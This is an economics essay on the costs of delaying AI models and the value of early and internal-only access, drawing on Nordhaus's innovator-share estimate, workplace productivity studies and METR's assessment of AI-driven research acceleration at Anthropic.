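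Researchers have little evidence about what the new AI laws do. The launch data for Europe end in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce its rules. They cover only four large developers, so a startup that avoided the EU would not appear in them. The data also measure Europe's wait from the American launch date. If a developer held a model back everywhere for two months to satisfy European law, the recorded delay would be zero. State laws are even harder to study because developers release a model across the whole country at once, so researchers cannot compare New York with New Jersey. To measure such delays, a researcher would need the developers' own records of when each model was ready and what delayed its release.

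There is even less evidence on the benefits. Philipson and colleagues could compare years of life saved with years lost, because hospitals record deaths and regulators record which drugs they withdraw. California started collecting reports of serious AI incidents only in January, and these cover only incidents that happened despite the rules, so they can't be used to count the ones the rules prevented.

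## Who gains from a new technology, and what early access is worth

The harm from a delay depends on how much people would have gained from the product. In most industries, nearly all the benefit of an innovation goes to people other than the innovator, so the public loses a lot when a product stays off the market. Frontier AI may be partly an exception, because a developer can keep a model to itself and use it to build the next one.

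### What innovators keep

Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest reached customers as lower prices.

Suppose competing factories all make a part for $10 and sell it at that price, until one of them finds a way to make it for $8. If it could keep the whole saving, it would go on charging $10. The fraction of the saving it keeps is the appropriability ratio, which Nordhaus put at about 7% in the first year. At that ratio the factory charges $8.14, keeping 14 cents and saving its customers $1.86. The 14 cents is profit above a normal return on the money invested, so the factory has already covered its research costs.

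These extra profits shrink as rivals copy the method, patents expire and better products appear. Nordhaus assumed that they erode at 20% a year, so the innovator's share falls from 7% to 2.6% after five years and 0.9% after ten. The benefit to society continues. To find the innovator's overall share, add up the profits and the total benefit over all future years, counting later years for less. If α is the first-year share, λ the rate of erosion and ρ the discount rate, and we ignore economic growth,

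share = αρ / (ρ + λ).

With α at 0.07, λ at 0.20 and ρ at 0.10, the share is 2.3%. Nordhaus, who also allowed for growth of 3% a year, got 2.2%, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3% under other assumptions. The table uses the simplified formula to show how the share would change if profits eroded faster or more slowly.

| Erosion per year | Time until half the first-year share is gone | Innovator's overall share |
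|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 years | 1.2% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 2.3% |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 3.5% |
| 5% | 13.9 years | 4.7% |
| None | Never | 7% |

Even an innovator that nobody ever copied would keep only 7%. To keep more, it would need to start with a larger share.

Nordhaus inferred the innovators' share from profit margins across the economy, without tracking individual innovations. If innovators kept much of the benefit, margins should have been clearly higher when productivity was growing fast. They were only slightly higher, which implied a first-year share of between 5% and 10%. He could not also estimate the rate of erosion from these data, so he took it from studies of how long owners keep paying to renew their patents. In one version of the estimate, assuming 10% erosion instead of 20% halved the first-year share, from 7.8% to 3.9%. The table therefore illustrates what would happen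 if copying actually slowed, and we shouldn't use it to reinterpret the historical figure.

The 2.2% is also an average over thousands of mostly ordinary improvements. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) points out that nobody can keep the benefit of better weather forecasting to themselves, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the benefit of their drugs. Frontier AI has features of both. Very few companies can build the best models, but Nordhaus doubted that information businesses could hold on to their profits, because information is cheap to copy. His *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) blamed the technology bubble of the 1990s on investors who overlooked this.

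As a rough exercise, suppose a developer starts by keeping half the benefit of a new model, about seven times the average, but its advantage halves every six months as rivals catch up. The formula gives an overall share of 3.4%. A developer could keep a much larger share by releasing a stronger model before each advantage runs out, as the leading companies try to do.

Nordhaus's estimate gives little information about who gets the other 97.8%. It groups together everyone except the innovator, from a bank that uses AI to cut its costs to a patient who gets a cheaper diagnosis. Nordhaus also assumes that the innovator sells something. If the factory had kept its new method secret and made no more parts with it, its customers would have saved nothing.

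### Which workers and firms gain

The best-known field study of AI at work is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. It followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company as the company gradually introduced an assistant that used an early OpenAI model to suggest replies during chats. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most. The best workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

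The assistant was trained on past conversations to identify which replies worked, so it spread the best workers' methods to everyone else. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience who did not. Some of the improvement remained when the assistant was briefly unavailable, which suggests that workers had learned from it.

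Results were very different for people running their own businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. On average the adviser made no difference. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, but struggling ones did 8% to 10% worse. A support worker gets a suggested answer to a specific question, whereas a shopkeeper has to decide what to ask and which of several plausible suggestions to follow. Someone who is bad at running a business may also be bad at making those choices.

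In a 2026 experiment, *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning showed some of 515 startups how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned about 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The revenue result is less reliable because revenue varies so much between young companies. All the startups could already buy AI tools, and the ones that did better had received only examples of how to use them.

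Workers don't automatically share in their employers' gains. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, and an early version of the paper estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain showed up as higher earnings. The effect on pay and hours was close to zero, even in the occupations where people used chatbots most.

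Some people may lose out altogether. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used American payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to that of less exposed workers after late 2022. It is hard to be sure that AI caused the fall, since technology companies also cut hiring for other reasons in those years. But the fall is a reason not to assume that AI will help all beginners because it helped those who already had jobs in a call centre.

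### What users gain, and what a newer model adds

Economists can estimate how much consumers benefit from a product by asking how much money they would want in return for going without it. Collis and Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI in 2025 and found that the average American user wanted about $98 to give it up for a month. With about 82 million adult users, that came to $97 billion a year. AI companies' American revenue from these products was only about $7 billion in 2024. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the consumer benefit at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

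These numbers fit Nordhaus's finding that customers get most of the benefit, but companies' revenue has grown very quickly since then. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Todd expects the price of AI to stay below its value to users because of fierce competition from open-source models.

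But $98 is what people want for giving up generative AI entirely. If a company withholds only its newest model, its customers can still use the previous one, so they lose much less. We need to know how much better people work with a new model than with the previous one.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali measured how much time newer models save workers. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did typical tasks from their jobs with help from one of 13 models of different ages. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%. At that rate, a worker who has to wait six months for a new model takes about 4% longer in the meantime, which adds about two and a half minutes to an hour-long task. The improvement was smaller on tasks that required the model to use other software.

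Four per cent would be a large sum across a whole economy, but it is a small loss for an individual worker. Everyone in the experiment was doing work that people could already do with an older model or with none, so the estimate leaves out the value of a model that does something entirely new, such as designing a protein that a laboratory would otherwise never have found. The experiment also used models that predate those able to work on their own for a day. The 8% is therefore a reasonable guide to what an office loses by waiting, but not to what a research laboratory loses.

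### Faster research inside Anthropic

The most valuable use of a frontier model may be building the next one, and its developer can start on that before anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how much a developer gains this way.

Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic provided METR with test scores for unreleased models, training records and interviews with staff. METR did not request or receive access to the models themselves. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their conclusion applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

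The published part of the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. It relies mainly on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this ratio could be from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the tests are, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

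METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR has a good reputation for this kind of work, and Anthropic didn't pay it, but outsiders can't check the reasoning and have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. One researcher at Anthropic said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

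In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better and probably do save programmers time, but the same optimism could easily have inflated the Anthropic staff's estimate.

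Even if staff really were 12 times faster, the company's progress would speed up much less, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Better models come from more computing power as well as better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, researchers must improve their methods two to three times as fast to double overall progress. They also need computing power to test ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra guesses that doubling overall progress currently takes about ten times as much work, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

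This is close to the staff's estimate of 12, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. If labour mattered a little more than computing, Cotra's method would give a much lower figure.

### How internal use could prolong a lead

If the central estimates are right, Anthropic's research moves at twice its old pace, so six months of work produces as much progress as a year used to, a gain of roughly six months. If AI is responsible for 80% of the speed-up, it accounts for almost five of those months. That is an upper limit on the time exclusive use could save, because METR's estimate covers all of Anthropic's use of AI, including models that anyone can buy. Nobody has published an estimate of the part that comes from internal-only models.

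A company's lead also depends on how fast its rivals improve. Suppose two companies each improve their models by one unit a month, and one is three units ahead, a lead of three months. If only the leader doubles its pace, it will be nine units ahead after six months, and its rival will need nine months at the old pace to cover that gap. If both double their pace, the gap stays at three units, but the rival can cover it in six weeks. A lead therefore gets shorter in time when every developer speeds up equally. METR's finding would be evidence of a growing lead only if other companies were speeding up less than Anthropic, and METR measured only Anthropic.

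Companies without a frontier model of their own have to use what the frontier developers sell, and they can afford much less of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. Even a customer who got a model on the same day as Anthropic's staff couldn't run thousands of copies of it day and night.

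Outsiders may also not notice that a lead is growing. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at publicly sold models could think that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included.

The worry is that each model will speed up work on the next by more than the last one did. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found a faster pace of development and no obvious shortage of computing power or data that would stop the acceleration from continuing. METR also said that people were still in charge of the research and that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although staff described early signs that it soon might.

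### Imitation, and results that anyone can use

Other developers keep catching up. Open-weight models have mostly been three to seven months behind the best closed models on sale, and several companies are close to each other at the frontier. Rivals can hire a leader's staff, read its papers and work out its methods for themselves. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is evidence that imitation is a threat, since there would be little point in hiding methods that nobody could copy.

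Keeping a model internal closes off one way for competitors to catch up, because they can't distil a model whose outputs they never see. But the company also gives up revenue from the model, which it needs to pay for the computing power behind its lead.

The public can benefit from an internal model without using it if the developer publishes what the model produces. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every complex linear transformation maps at least one line through the origin into itself. This lets mathematicians break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces. The problem is whether something similar is always true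 in a Hilbert space, a kind of space that can have infinitely many dimensions and is the mathematical setting for quantum mechanics. An internal Claude model proved that it isn't by constructing a counterexample.

Anthropic published the paper with a version of the proof that a computer can check, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the group rebuilt the proof independently and ran it through three checking programs, which all accepted it. Mathematicians anywhere could use the result from the day it was published, although they still can't use the model that found it.

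An earlier such result came in August, when an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says where certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie. It failed, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The company published that proof too, and said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the whole hypothesis. The full proof of November 2026, which an Anthropic mathematician found using a research version of Claude, is also public.

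Published software can be more useful in practice than a proof. In September, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) described how an internal model rewrote more than 30 open-source programs that scientists use to predict and design molecules. The new versions ran about four times as fast on average, and Anthropic released all the code. In an earlier protein-design project, the company allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target. If the whole job ran four times as fast, the same work would cost about $2,500, which could bring it within reach of a small university laboratory that has never had access to Mythos.

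These examples show that a developer can withhold a model and still share some of what it produces. But Anthropic chose which problems to work on and when to publish, and a laboratory studying a neglected disease can't put its own questions to the internal model. The company also has a strong reason to publish a famous proof, which attracts customers and researchers and gives away little that a competitor could use. It has an incentive to keep a better training method secret. Publication can therefore spread the scientific benefits of an internal model widely without shortening its developer's lead.

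### When a head start lasts

Whether a lead lasts depends on two rates. Suppose that a developer's lead helps it to build its next model, so that each year the lead grows by a fraction *a* of its size, while imitation removes a fraction λ. A lead that starts at L₀ months will be

L(t) = L₀ e^((a − λ)t)

months after t years. If *a* is 0.3 and λ is 0.8, for example, a six-month lead shrinks to 3.6 months after a year. If *a* is 1.0 instead, it grows to 7.3 months. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either rate for AI. Most technologies in Nordhaus's data probably had an *a* close to zero, because a better photocopier doesn't help its maker to invent the next one. AI is unusual because its product can do research.

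To measure the two rates, researchers would need to know when staff at each developer first had each capability. Anthropic gave METR one such date, the day a model became available to most employees. With the same dates from several companies, researchers could see whether the leader's advantage grew or shrank over three or four generations of models. A single large jump, such as Mythos Preview, isn't enough evidence, because a rival may match it a few months later. METR is also one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, so it could make the comparison if both companies agreed.

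For companies that only use AI, the lasting value of early access depends on whether they stay ahead after competitors get the same model. In the call-centre study, most of the improvement appeared within two months of a worker getting the assistant. An employer that adopted it a year late would have missed a year of higher productivity but could then have caught up quickly. Early access does lasting harm to competitors when a company uses it to get something they can't get later, such as a drug patent or a long contract with a hospital. Scientists kept working less on Celera's genes even after the data became free, whereas inventors returned to the ideas in secret wartime patents within a few years. A lottery for early access could show whether restrictions prevent attacks and whether the winners are still ahead a year after the losers get the model.
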